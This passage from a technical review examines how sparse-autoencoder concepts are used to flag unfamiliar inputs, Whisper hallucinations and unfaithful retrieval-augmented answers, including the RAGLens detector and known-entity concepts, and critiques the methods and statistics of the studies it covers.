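Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of an unusual input into one number, the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

The first term is the SAE's squared reconstruction error for the activation x, divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data. In the second term, z_i is the activation of concept i, and p_i is the fraction of training examples on which that concept was active. A concept active on half of the examples adds nothing, because log 1 is zero. Rarer concepts add more, and more common ones lower the score.

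In the earlier example, the token "bridge" had activations of 2 for concept 1 and 3 for concept 2, with a squared error of 0.02. Suppose that s is also 0.02, and that concept 1 was active on 10% of the training data and concept 2 on 1%. With natural logarithms, the score is

1 + 2 × log 9 + 3 × log 99 ≈ 1 + 4.4 + 13.8 = 19.2

If concept 2 had been active on only 0.1% of the training data, the score would be 26.1, although the token would still have two active concepts. The paper describes the score as a combination of reconstruction error and L0, but the second term depends on how strong and rare the concepts are, so one strong, rare concept can add more to the score than several weak, common ones.

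The two terms appear to be on different scales, although the researchers write that the divisions put them on a similar one. The first term is by definition about 1 for a typical token in the training data, but the mean score for stories without typos was 527.9. If the researchers' code follows the formula, nearly all of that comes from the second term. With typos in half of the words, the mean rose to 568.7.

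The score detects typos well. The researchers compared it with two older measures: entropy, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average of the training data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. The table shows how well each one separated stories with typos from stories without them.

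| Measure | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The Mahalanobis distance needs no SAE, so the SAE's contribution here is the fairly small difference between the first two rows. The score was also useful for choosing training examples. Further training the small GPT-2 on stories with typos that were above the 70th percentile of energy reduced its final loss by over 3% compared with training it on those in the bottom tenth. The benefit was minor in Llama, probably because its training data already contained many typos.

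However, unusual inputs can still be clear. Passages from Shakespeare had a mean energy of 600.4, well above that of stories with typos in half of their words, and modern poems had 558.0. Shakespeare's plays are coherent, but they are very different from the children's stories on which the researchers trained both the model and the SAE. The score therefore seems to measure unfamiliarity. For a summariser, this could cause false alarms on well-written articles that are unlike the training data.

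The researchers also tried to correct the effects of unusual inputs. They used Spoken-SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about passages that a speech recogniser has transcribed with errors. With 5,000 pairs of garbled and clean passages, they trained small additions to Llama so that its concept activations on the garbled version moved towards the average for clean ones. Exact-match accuracy on garbled passages rose from 49.5% to 58.3%. But it also rose on clean passages, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than removing concepts that transcription errors triggered. Perhaps the model got better at this kind of task. Training it on the same passages without an SAE would be a useful comparison.

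### Invented transcripts in Whisper

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes writes fluent sentences when a recording contains only traffic noise or a barking dog. Because there are no words to transcribe, any text it produces is unsupported, and researchers don't need a judge model to compare it with a source. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts in the part of Whisper that processes audio could be used to predict and prevent these hallucinations.

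The hallucination labels came from Whisper's built-in filter, not from reading the transcripts. The filter discards a clip if the model assigns a low probability to speech and also has low confidence in its own text. A non-speech clip counted as a hallucination if it passed this filter, as 72.6% of the test clips did with the small version of Whisper and 86.9% did with the large one. Because the labels depend on Whisper's confidence, a probe that predicts them partly predicts that confidence.

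Aparin and colleagues trained one probe on SAE concepts and one on raw activations. Averaged over all layers, the AUROCs on the full test set were 0.74 for concepts and 0.76 for raw activations in the small model, and 0.80 for concepts and 0.77 for raw activations in the large one. Neither kind of probe has a clear advantage. Between 50 and 100 concepts were enough for nearly the best result.

In a second experiment, they changed the activations of the most predictive concepts while Whisper processed the audio, lowering those that predicted hallucination and raising those that predicted its absence. The table shows how often non-speech clips passed the filter, along with error rates on real speech from one English and one Chinese test set.

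| Model and change | Non-speech clips that pass | Word errors, English | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.6% | 3.5% | 22.0% |
| Small, 25 concepts at layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.5% | 79.0% |
| Small, 25 concepts at layer 1 | 0.9% | 124.0% | 750.8% |
| Large, none | 86.9% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Large, 10 concepts at layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 59.9% |

For English, the reduction is impressive and the cost moderate. For Chinese, the change makes Whisper nearly useless. The row for layer 1 shows why a lower hallucination rate is not enough by itself. There, almost no noise clips passed the filter, but the model could no longer transcribe speech either. (Error rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

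This experiment can't test whether confabulation comes with more active concepts, because Aparin and colleagues used SAEs that keep exactly 50 concepts active at each moment, whatever the recording contains. The results do show that which concepts are active carries information about invented text, even when their number is constant.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) also used SAEs with a fixed number of active concepts, on image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They compared each new image's active concepts with the average for its predicted class. For a vision transformer, low similarity identified images of unfamiliar kinds of object with an average AUROC of 0.924. They also had GPT-5.5 name the concepts from example images, and found that the names of active concepts matched ordinary images better than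 unusual ones. This is closer to what Suresh and colleagues' theory requires, because it concerns whether the concepts fit the input. But the classifiers only named objects, so the study doesn't show that a poor fit leads to confabulated text.

### From extra concepts to confabulation

The most direct test of whether a high number of active concepts (L0) leads to errors used CLIP. L0 predicted which photographs CLIP mislabelled with an AUROC of only 0.648, and Suresh and colleagues got 0.613 with shuffled photographs. CLIP mislabelled shuffled photographs more often, but L0 was no better at identifying which ones. A wrong label is also only a rough stand-in for confabulation, because CLIP picks labels from a list and doesn't write text.

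The theory predicts that articles which activate more concepts lead to less faithful summaries, but the paper doesn't report a test of this. An article can also activate many concepts for good reasons, such as covering several subjects. The probe's R² of 0.271 doesn't settle whether the prediction holds, because the probe used the pattern of active concepts and could have had the same R² if every article had activated an equal number of concepts.

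Adding typos to MMLU questions lowers accuracy and raises the number of active concepts, but the extra concepts may not cause the errors. Typos could separately make a question harder to understand and activate more concepts. A better analysis would compare individual questions with equal numbers of typos. If the extra concepts distract the model, the questions it newly gets wrong should be those with the largest increase in concepts. MMLU is also a closed-book test, so even a clear result would apply to factuality and not faithfulness.

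Researchers could test this directly by adapting the typo experiment to Gemma 2B. They could add typos to copies of the 1,006 passages, have the model summarise both versions, and use HHEM to compare each summary with the clean passage. Then they could check whether the hallucination score rose most for the passages whose concept count rose most. Since each passage would be its own control, differences in subject and length between articles would not affect the comparison.

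### Extra concepts in the model or in the SAE

All of these counts come from an SAE, which is a neural network with its own training data. If an input is out of distribution for the SAE, the SAE may need more concepts to describe an activation that the language model handles normally. The extra concepts would then come from the SAE, and the language model may not have activated any unsupported concepts.

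The toy SAE with four concepts shows how this can happen. Its directions were (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector (2, 3, 4) needs only two of them, because it equals 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8). The vector (2, 4, 1) needs three, because no direction in the dictionary combines the last two numbers in that ratio. If (0, 4, 1) represents a single concept in the language model, but the SAE never learned it because it was rare in the training data, the count goes up by one even though the model activated the same number of concepts for both vectors.

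The Pythia SAEs trained on about 205 million tokens of educational web text, while Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens from a much wider range of sources, so jumbled text is probably less familiar to the SAEs than to the model. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh and colleagues report that both typos and Shakespeare increase the SAE's reconstruction error. They take this as a sign that the activations have left the region the model knows, but an SAE applied outside its training data would produce the same result.

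The SAE distorted Whisper's activations for Chinese speech, which the model itself had learned to transcribe. The large version of Whisper gets 9.3% of characters wrong on the Chinese test set. When Aparin and colleagues passed its activations through the SAE without changing any concepts, the error rate rose to an average of 19.1% across layers. They suggest that the SAE had no Chinese speech in its training data.

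An SAE can also describe a model poorly on ordinary text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the activations of Llama 3 8B at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers normally. The model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same only 18% of the time with the replacement at layer 16, and 67% of the time at layer 30. The experiment kept only the 64 strongest concepts per token, which may be fewer than these SAEs need. The damage was much smaller in Gemma 2B, where the average loss rose from 5.94 to 6.41 bits per token. How reliable a concept count is therefore depends on the model, layer and SAE.

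A related objection to the noise experiment is that an SAE can produce concepts that seem meaningful from the structure of the data alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The resulting concepts scored about as interpretable on an automatic test as those from trained models. CLIP with random weights would be the matching control for the noise SAEs. It would test steerability especially well, since an untrained CLIP has no useful labels to steer towards.

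Suresh and colleagues have replied to parts of this criticism. They designed the purity and steerability tests to rule out artefacts of the SAE, and they say they don't regard SAEs as "perfect oracles for interpretability". Their 2026 paper addresses the differences between seeds. They argue that a count or an energy score reflects the space the concepts span together, so it can be reliable even if no single concept is. To check this, they trained three more SAEs on the TinyStories model from new starting weights and got nearly identical results each time.

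The agreement between the TinyStories SAEs is a good answer to the objection about random seeds, but not to the one about training data. All of these SAEs learned from stories without typos, so they should all have the same difficulty with typos, and we would expect them to agree under either explanation. The small GPT-2 can't separate the two explanations either, because the researchers trained it on the same stories, so typos are unfamiliar to both the model and the SAE. The fall in MMLU accuracy is better evidence for the researchers' explanation. It shows that typos disturb the models themselves, though not that the extra concepts are the disturbance.

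Training an SAE on a mix of clean and misspelled text would help answer the question. If typos still activated more concepts in the new SAE, at the same reconstruction error as for clean text, the increase would probably come from the model. If the difference disappeared, most of it was due to the old SAE's limited training. In either case, the energy score could still be used to warn of unfamiliar text, since input that is strange to an SAE is often strange to the model too. But only the first result would support the claim that models respond to unclear input by activating concepts that the input does not justify.

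## RAGLens: detecting unfaithful answers from the model's own output

The Gemma 2B probe makes its prediction before the model writes the summary. A detector can instead run after the model has answered, using the concepts active on the answer's words. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector, RAGLens, which was trained on answers that human annotators had checked against their sources.

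RAGLens appends a finished answer to the prompt that contains the source and runs the whole text through a language model. The attention blocks bring information from the source into the vectors of the answer's tokens. If the answer dates the Harwick bridge to 1923, for example, the vector for "1923" can reflect the news item's date of 1932. A concept active on that token could therefore respond to the mismatch, which no concept in the passage alone could do.

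The procedure has four steps:

1. At one layer, usually near the middle of the model, an SAE converts the vector of every answer token into concept activations. The public SAE for Llama 2 7B has 131,072 concepts and keeps 192 of them active at each token.
2. Max pooling over the answer's tokens gives one value per concept. It ignores the tokens of the source.
3. The researchers rank the concepts by mutual information with the label (faithful or unfaithful) and keep the top 1,000.
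4. A generalized additive model combines the 1,000 values into a probability that the answer is unfaithful.

### Ranking concepts by mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a concept's pooled value reduces uncertainty about the label:

mutual information = H(label) − H(label | concept)

H is entropy, measured in bits. A label that is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label known for certain has an entropy of 0. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are unfaithful, and a concept is active in 20 of the unfaithful answers and 5 of the faithful ones. Among the 25 answers with the concept, 80% are unfaithful, which leaves an entropy of 0.72 bits. Among the other 75, 40% are unfaithful, which leaves 0.97 bits. The weighted average is 0.91 bits, so the concept provides about 0.09 bits of information about the label.

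Real activations vary in strength, so Xiong and colleagues sort each concept's pooled values into up to 50 bins and apply the same calculation to the bins. Unlike the covariances in PLS, this calculation can find a concept that predicts unfaithful answers only at medium strength. However, it evaluates each concept separately, so the top 1,000 may include many near-duplicates, and the ranking misses concepts that are informative only in combination.

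When Xiong and colleagues reduced the number of concepts from 1,024 to 1, performance fell much more slowly if they kept the highest-ranked concepts than if they chose concepts at random.

### One shape function

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each concept its own curve, called a shape function, and adds up the results:

log-odds of unfaithful = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

Here z₁ is the pooled activation of the first concept, f₁ is its shape function, and β₀ is a constant. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the answer is unfaithful to the probability that it is faithful. RAGLens uses the Explainable Boosting Machine, a version of the GAM that *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of lookup tables. Training cycles through the tables, adjusting one at a time in small steps, so that the order of the inputs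 doesn't matter.

Suppose that one concept marks unsupported numbers and has this table:

| Highest activation in the answer | Share of training answers | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | −0.3 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 20% | +0.3 |
| Above 2 | 10% | +1.5 |

Each concept's contribution averages zero over the training answers. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that without this constraint, one could add any amount to a shape function and subtract it from β₀ without changing the predictions. If β₀ is −0.4 and the other 999 concepts contribute −0.5 in total, an answer with an activation of 3 has log-odds of −0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, or a probability of 65%. The same answer with an activation of 0 has log-odds of −0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −1.2, or a probability of 23%.

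A logistic regression would replace the table with a straight line, so that every unit of activation added the same amount. On RAGTruth's summaries, switching from logistic regression to the GAM raised the AUC from 0.766 to 0.819 with the same selection method. The GAM also did better than a small neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, which are both more complex. This suggests that each concept's effect is curved, but that the effects mostly add together without complicated interactions.

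### The max-pooling theorem

Xiong and colleagues support max pooling with a theorem about a single concept in an answer of T tokens. At each token, the concept is active with probability p₁ if the answer is unfaithful and p₀ if it is faithful. The theorem assumes that:

- activations at different tokens are independent
- an active concept has the same distribution of strengths in both kinds of answer
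- activations are so rare that the expected number per answer is far below one

The mutual information between the pooled value and the label is then approximately

π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2) × T(p₁ − p₀)² / p̄

where π is the share of unfaithful answers and p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₀. In other words, the pooled value carries information whenever the two probabilities differ. The information grows in proportion to the length of the answer and to the square of the difference. If half of the answers are unfaithful, each has 100 tokens, and the concept is active on 0.1% of tokens in unfaithful answers and 0.02% in faithful ones, the formula gives about 0.02 bits.

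The theorem doesn't favour max pooling over averaging. Under its assumptions, averaging over the tokens would work just as well, because the average is also above zero whenever the concept was active at least once. The assumption that a concept's activations on different tokens are independent is also unrealistic, since a concept for a topic or a phrase is often active on several neighbouring tokens. The assumption that activations are rare is more plausible for most concepts. The average concept in the Llama 2 7B SAE is active on 0.15% of tokens, or about 0.2 times in an answer of 150 tokens, but the most common concepts are active far more often.

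The theorem also treats all answers as equally long. In practice, a longer answer gives a concept more chances to be active and the model more chances to make a mistake. A concept with equal probabilities in both kinds of answer could still predict the label because it reflects length.

The experimental evidence for pooling is better. Xiong and colleagues compared pooling with using only the answer's last token. Pooling raised the AUC from 0.751 to 0.819 on summaries and from 0.810 to 0.884 on question answering. On data-to-text, where a model writes a short overview of a business from structured data, it raised the AUC only from 0.830 to 0.845.

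### Accuracy on RAGTruth and Dolly

In the main comparison, Llama 2 7B and 13B each process their own answers. Dolly is a second human-labelled set, in which every source document is relevant and accurate.

| Answers | RAGLens, AUC | Strongest rival, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.841 | 0.746 (ReDeEP) |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.850 (ITI) |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.876 | 0.795 (ReDeEP) |
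| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.842 (ReDeEP) |

ReDeEP combines internal measurements of how much the model attends to the source and how strongly its non-attention blocks, which are thought to supply stored knowledge, change its predictions. ITI uses linear probes on internal activations. On RAGTruth with the 13B model, P(True), which involves asking the model whether its answer is true, nearly matched ITI at 0.850.

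RAGLens's AUC lead of 0.095 on RAGTruth with the 7B model is unlikely to be due to chance, since an AUC of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with about 450 test answers. Its lead of 0.015 on Dolly with the 13B model is much less convincing.

Some of the figures for the competing methods should be read with caution. Those for ReDeEP on RAGTruth match the figures quoted from ReDeEP's original paper in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025), so Xiong and colleagues apparently copied them instead of rerunning the method. Three weaker methods, including perplexity, have the same AUCs for the 7B and 13B models to four decimal places. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such a match, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

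RAGTruth also mixes three tasks with very different error rates, and Dubanowska and colleagues got an AUC of 0.712 for Llama 2 7B just by labelling every data-to-text answer unfaithful. Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens on each task separately and got AUCs between 0.819 and 0.884, which shows that it does more than recognise the task. But the overall AUC in those tests is 0.881 instead of 0.841, so the results seem to come from answers by several models.

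Mixing answers from different models creates another shortcut. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth's question answering, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers are unfaithful, compared with 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's. A detector could therefore do well by recognising GPT-4's style. None of the published figures for RAGLens on RAGTruth is clearly limited to one task and one answering model.

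### Models as readers of other models' answers

RAGLens can check an answer written by another model because it only needs the text. Xiong and colleagues tried this with six open models and compared each detector with the same model's verdict after step-by-step reasoning. RAGLens did better in every case, and larger models generally made better detectors. The researchers conclude that models contain more information than they express in their answers.

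RAGLens has the same advantage in this comparison that the Gemma 2B probe had over untrained methods. It learned from thousands of human labels, while the models gave their verdicts without any examples. Llama 2 7B is a very weak baseline, since its verdicts on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. Fine-tuning each model on the same labels to give verdicts would be a fairer test of whether its activations contain knowledge that it cannot express.

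RAGLens can also detect unfaithful answers written by other models. A model reading another model's answer has no access to the writer's uncertainty or intentions, so it can only compare the text with the source and with what it learned in training. RAGLens may mostly rely on this comparison even for a model's own answers. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), a detector that used the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC of 0.840 on Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers, almost the same as RAGLens with Llama 2 7B's own activations.

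### A concept for unsupported numbers

Concept 22790 in Llama 3.1 8B is one of the most predictive concepts for RAGTruth. Its shape function rises steadily, so stronger activation always raises the predicted risk. In the paper's examples, it is active on the words "at the age of" before an age that the source doesn't mention, and on "be released in" before an invented month. GPT-5 named it "unsupported numeric/time specifics" after examining 24 examples. Other concepts lower the predicted risk, such as concept 17721, which is active on important words the answer takes from the source, like "arrested".

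To test the description of concept 22790, Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-5 only that description and 24 new examples, with the three most active tokens in each marked, and had it estimate how active the concept was. Its estimates correlated with the real activations at 0.67, so the description captures a good part of the concept's behaviour, though less than half of the variation. In a collection of ordinary chats, one of the strongest activations was in a medical note that said symptoms had lasted "two days", although the conversation gave no duration.

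In a few examples, the researchers also changed the concept's activation just before the model wrote the number:

| Start of the sentence | Activation −20 | Activation 0 | Activation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "age of", no age in the source | 30 | 25 | an unspecified age |
| "scheduled to be released in", no date in the source | 2016 | the future | an unspecified time frame |

The concept predicts unfaithful answers, but strengthening it made these answers more faithful. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the concept reflects the model's awareness that a number might be unsupported. If this is right, the concept works like an alarm, and switching it off could make answers less faithful. Suresh and colleagues switched off their ten predictive concepts in Gemma 2B in this way.

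These are only two sentences, and the paper has no control that strengthened unrelated concepts by the same amount. The value −20 is also artificial, because a concept activation can't be negative. Still, the examples show that the direction in which a concept predicts errors can differ from the direction in which it affects them.

Many concepts become active too late for such an intervention. Concept 71784 in Llama 2 13B responds to invented opening hours and ratings, but typically only once the model is writing them. Xiong and colleagues therefore chose to correct answers afterwards.

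### Changing the source while keeping the answer

A concept that responds to numbers in general would also predict errors, because numbers are often wrong. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a different concept in Llama 3.1 8B, number 37877, which GPT-5 described as marking precise numbers without support in the retrieved passages. For one example from each RAGTruth task, Xiong and colleagues kept an unfaithful answer fixed, edited the source, and measured the concept again on the same words.

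The first source was a news article about a US military medal. It reported that eligibility had been renewed from January 1 but gave no year, and the model's summary added 2021. When the researchers inserted 2023 into the article, the concept stayed highly active on the date. When they inserted 2021, so that the article supported the summary, the activation fell sharply.

In the second example, the data for a Mexican restaurant gave Saturday hours of 10:30 to 15:30, but the model wrote that it closed at 4:00 PM. Changing the opening time in the data left the concept active, but changing the closing time to 16:00 made its activation drop. Since "4:00 PM" doesn't repeat the characters "16:00", the activation can't depend only on whether the same string appears in the source.

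In the third example, an answer about a candy thermometer gave the soft-ball stage of boiling sugar as 245–250°F. The passages gave that range for the firm-ball stage and 235–240°F for the soft-ball stage. The concept's activation fell when the researchers edited the passages to agree with the answer. It also fell when they removed the passages, although the answer was still wrong, so in this case the concept tracked faithfulness rather than factuality.

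This is a much better design than comparing different articles, since the answer's topic, length and wording stay the same. The two edits that left a contradiction in place also serve as controls, because they show that an edit alone doesn't lower the activation. However, the researchers used only three examples, all picked from cases where the concept was already highly active, and edited each by hand. An automatic version with a few hundred numbers would show how often the concept behaves this way. It could also test whether the other 999 concepts in the detector respond to the source.

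### Transfer to other data

Xiong and colleagues claim on their project page, *RAGLens* (2026), that the detector learns "reusable hallucination cues rather than benchmark-specific heuristics". They tested this by training the detector on one dataset and applying it to another. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 2 7B.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
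|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth supports the claim, since it scores only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than detectors trained on the target data. The detector trained on AggreFact contradicts the claim, since its AUC on RAGTruth is 0.533, close to guessing, and 0.467 for Llama 2 13B.

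Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because RAGTruth covers three tasks while the other two sets cover one each. But the part of TofuEval they used contains only meeting summaries, and training on it still gives 0.775 on RAGTruth. The age of the summarisers may matter more, because AggreFact's summaries come from older models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the newer models in the other sets. This wouldn't explain why transfer from RAGTruth to AggreFact works so well, unless RAGTruth contains most of the older kinds of error along with newer ones.

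The researchers also trained and tested on separate RAGTruth tasks, again with Llama 2 7B:

| Trained on | Tested on summaries | Tested on question answering | Tested on data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Question answering | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Data-to-text | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |

A detector trained on summaries works as well on question answering as on new summaries, but its AUC is only 0.644 on data-to-text. A detector trained on data-to-text almost fails on summaries. Many of the 1,000 concepts may be specific to a subject, which would explain the poor transfer. For example, concepts for opening hours and outdoor seating are useful for restaurant overviews but nearly useless for news.

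The detector may also transfer well between summaries and question answering partly because of which models wrote the answers. If these tests do mix several models' answers, the same models wrote the answers for both tasks, so a detector that had learned to associate GPT-4's style with faithfulness could use that association on both. Repeating the test with answers from only one model would remove this problem.

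### Sparse activations and the values before them

An ablation by Xiong and colleagues raises doubts about whether the useful information in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) lies in the few concepts that are active. An SAE's encoder computes sums called pre-activations, then sets most of them to zero. The SAE for Llama 3.2 1B keeps only 32 per token. The researchers trained RAGLens on this SAE's values before and after that step.

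| Dataset | Balanced accuracy, pre-activations | Balanced accuracy, sparse activations |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| AggreFact | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| TofuEval | 68.7% | 56.4% |

The sparse activations keep nearly all of the useful information on RAGTruth but lose about two thirds of the detector's advantage over guessing on TofuEval. Transcoders, a related kind of network, show the same pattern with a smaller drop on TofuEval, from 66.5% to 62.0%.

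With max pooling, a concept that is active anywhere in the answer usually has the same pooled value in both versions, so the extra information comes mainly from concepts that are never active. The sparse version sets all of these to zero, while the pre-activation version records how close each came to being active. On TofuEval, the detector therefore seems to rely heavily on concepts that the SAE marks as absent from the answer.

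This matters for interpretation because concepts are named from the examples that activate them most strongly. A slightly less negative sum for "unsupported numbers" doesn't mean that the concept is weakly present in the answer. Before any values are set to zero, each one is only a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, much like a dense probe's output. The theorem about max pooling also doesn't apply to these values, since it assumes that a concept's value is usually zero.

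However, the test used only one small model, and a different SAE might lose less. An obvious next step would be to test an SAE that allows more than 32 active concepts.

A second ablation replaced the concepts with the individual values in Llama 2 7B's residual stream and kept the selection and the GAM. The raw values did about as well as the concepts when the detector used many inputs, but worse when it used few, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. Here the SAE helps by concentrating the information in fewer inputs, which makes the detector easier to inspect. It doesn't seem to supply information that the raw activations lack.

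The choice of layer mattered more for some tasks than others. For summaries and question answering, the middle layers worked best, as in Gemma 2B. For data-to-text, performance was fairly flat from the first layers to the last. In the early layers, the model has done little processing that could compare an answer with its source, so the detector may be relying on simpler properties of the text there, such as whether it mentions opening hours.

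### Asking the model to revise its answer

Since a GAM adds up separate contributions, RAGLens can list the concepts that raised an answer's score and find the tokens on which they were most active. Xiong and colleagues used this to help Llama 2 7B correct 450 of its own RAGTruth answers. They told the model that its output contained hallucinations, and in one of two versions of the feedback they also listed the suspicious words. Three language models judged all the answers, and two people judged 45 of them.

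| Judge | Original answers unfaithful | After a general warning | After marking words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Every judge found fewer unfaithful answers after revision, and fewest when the model had seen the marked words. But the judges disagreed far more about how many answers were unfaithful than about how much the feedback helped. The shares that GPT-4o and o3 judged unfaithful differed by almost 27 percentage points on the same 450 original answers, while the largest improvement any automatic judge found was 5.6 points.

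The human result looks much better, but the difference is only seven of 45 answers: 32 (71.1%) versus 25 (55.6%). The two annotators agreed in 78.3% of cases, and would have agreed in slightly over half by chance, given how often they marked answers as unfaithful.

People also miss many errors unless they look very closely. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-annotated 408 RAGTruth examples, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Many unfaithful answers may therefore be labeled as faithful in the data used to train RAGLens.

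The experiment also lacks a control in which the same number of words are marked at random. The model might delete or soften those words too, and a shorter answer has fewer claims that can be wrong. Judges would need to check whether the revised answers still contained the information the user wanted.

RAGTruth would allow a more direct test of the words RAGLens highlights, because its annotators marked the unsupported parts of each answer. *CORTEX* (2026) evaluates a token-level detector against these marks. Xiong and colleagues report no such score for RAGLens, so we don't know how often it highlights the wrong words. A concept like 22790 would tend to highlight "at the age of" rather than the age itself. That might be good enough for revising the answer, but it would count as a miss in a strict test.

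### Compared with a forecast

Because RAGLens scores an answer after it is written, it has uses that the Gemma 2B forecast can't have. A system could sample several answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the best score, or check text from a model whose activations are unavailable, such as GPT-4. The medal and restaurant examples also show that some of RAGLens's concepts respond to a disagreement between answer and source, whereas a forecast can at most indicate that a passage is likely to cause one.

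RAGLens checks an answer only after the model has written it, so a system can't save that effort by sending a difficult passage to a stronger model first. The system also can't show the answer to the user word by word while waiting for a verdict, because max pooling uses the complete text. Concepts that become active just before an error might allow a warning mid-sentence, but Xiong and colleagues did not build a detector that does this.

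Because RAGLens needs the finished answer, it should also be compared with judges that read only the source and the answer. On RAGTruth's summaries, RAGLens with Llama 2 7B had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. Tamber and colleagues reported 64.4% for the small judge HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's news summaries and 85.1% for GPT-4o. With Llama 3.2 1B, RAGLens scored 73.1% on AggreFact and 68.7% on TofuEval's meetings, compared with 76.6% and 69.4% for HHEM. The test sets may not match exactly, but these figures don't suggest that using concept activations is more accurate than using a good text-only judge. RAGLens is cheaper to run than GPT-4o and easier to inspect.

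It is also unclear how much using the answer improves RAGLens's performance, because Xiong and colleagues report no version that uses only the source. Researchers could test this by applying the same selection and GAM to concepts from the prompt and then to concepts from the answer, with all answers coming from a single model on a single task. If the prompt-only version scored close to 0.819 on summaries, most of the detector's success would come from recognising difficult sources, as may be true of the Gemma 2B probe.

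## Concepts that mark what the model knows

When a model answers without a source, it often confabulates because it lacks the fact. For example, it may name a city when asked where an obscure basketball player was born. Several studies have found SAE concepts linked to this kind of error. The same concepts do not necessarily predict unfaithful summaries, because a model that has learned a subject well can still misreport a text about it.

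### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for concepts that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B state attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

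They recorded concept activations at the last token of each name and gave every concept a separation score:

separation score = share of known names with the concept active − share of unknown names with it active

A concept active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For concepts that mark unknown names, the score is the percentage of unknown names minus the percentage of known ones. The researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each concept by its lowest score. A concept that worked only for basketball players would rank below one that worked moderately well for all four categories. They also excluded concepts that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

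The concepts that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity concept is active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity concept is active on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues found similar concepts in Llama 3.1 8B.

They describe the separation as nearly complete on their own data, but leaving out the in-between entities made the task easier. A harder test used 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not know:

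| Share of new songs that activate the | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown-entity concept | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| known-entity concept | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

In both Gemma models, the unknown-entity concept missed almost half of the new songs. Some of these misses may be harmless, since a new song can have the same title as an old one. Still, a system that relied on this concept alone would often fail to detect an unfamiliar name.

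The predictability of the text explains very little about when these concepts activate. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a concept's activation and the probability of the token. Predictability would have been a simpler explanation for the concepts, because the end of a famous name is easy to guess from its beginning.

A larger limitation is that the label applies to the whole entity. A model that correctly states a player's birthplace and teams may still confabulate his date of birth, and the known-entity concept would not help predict the error.

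### Steering towards refusals and invented answers

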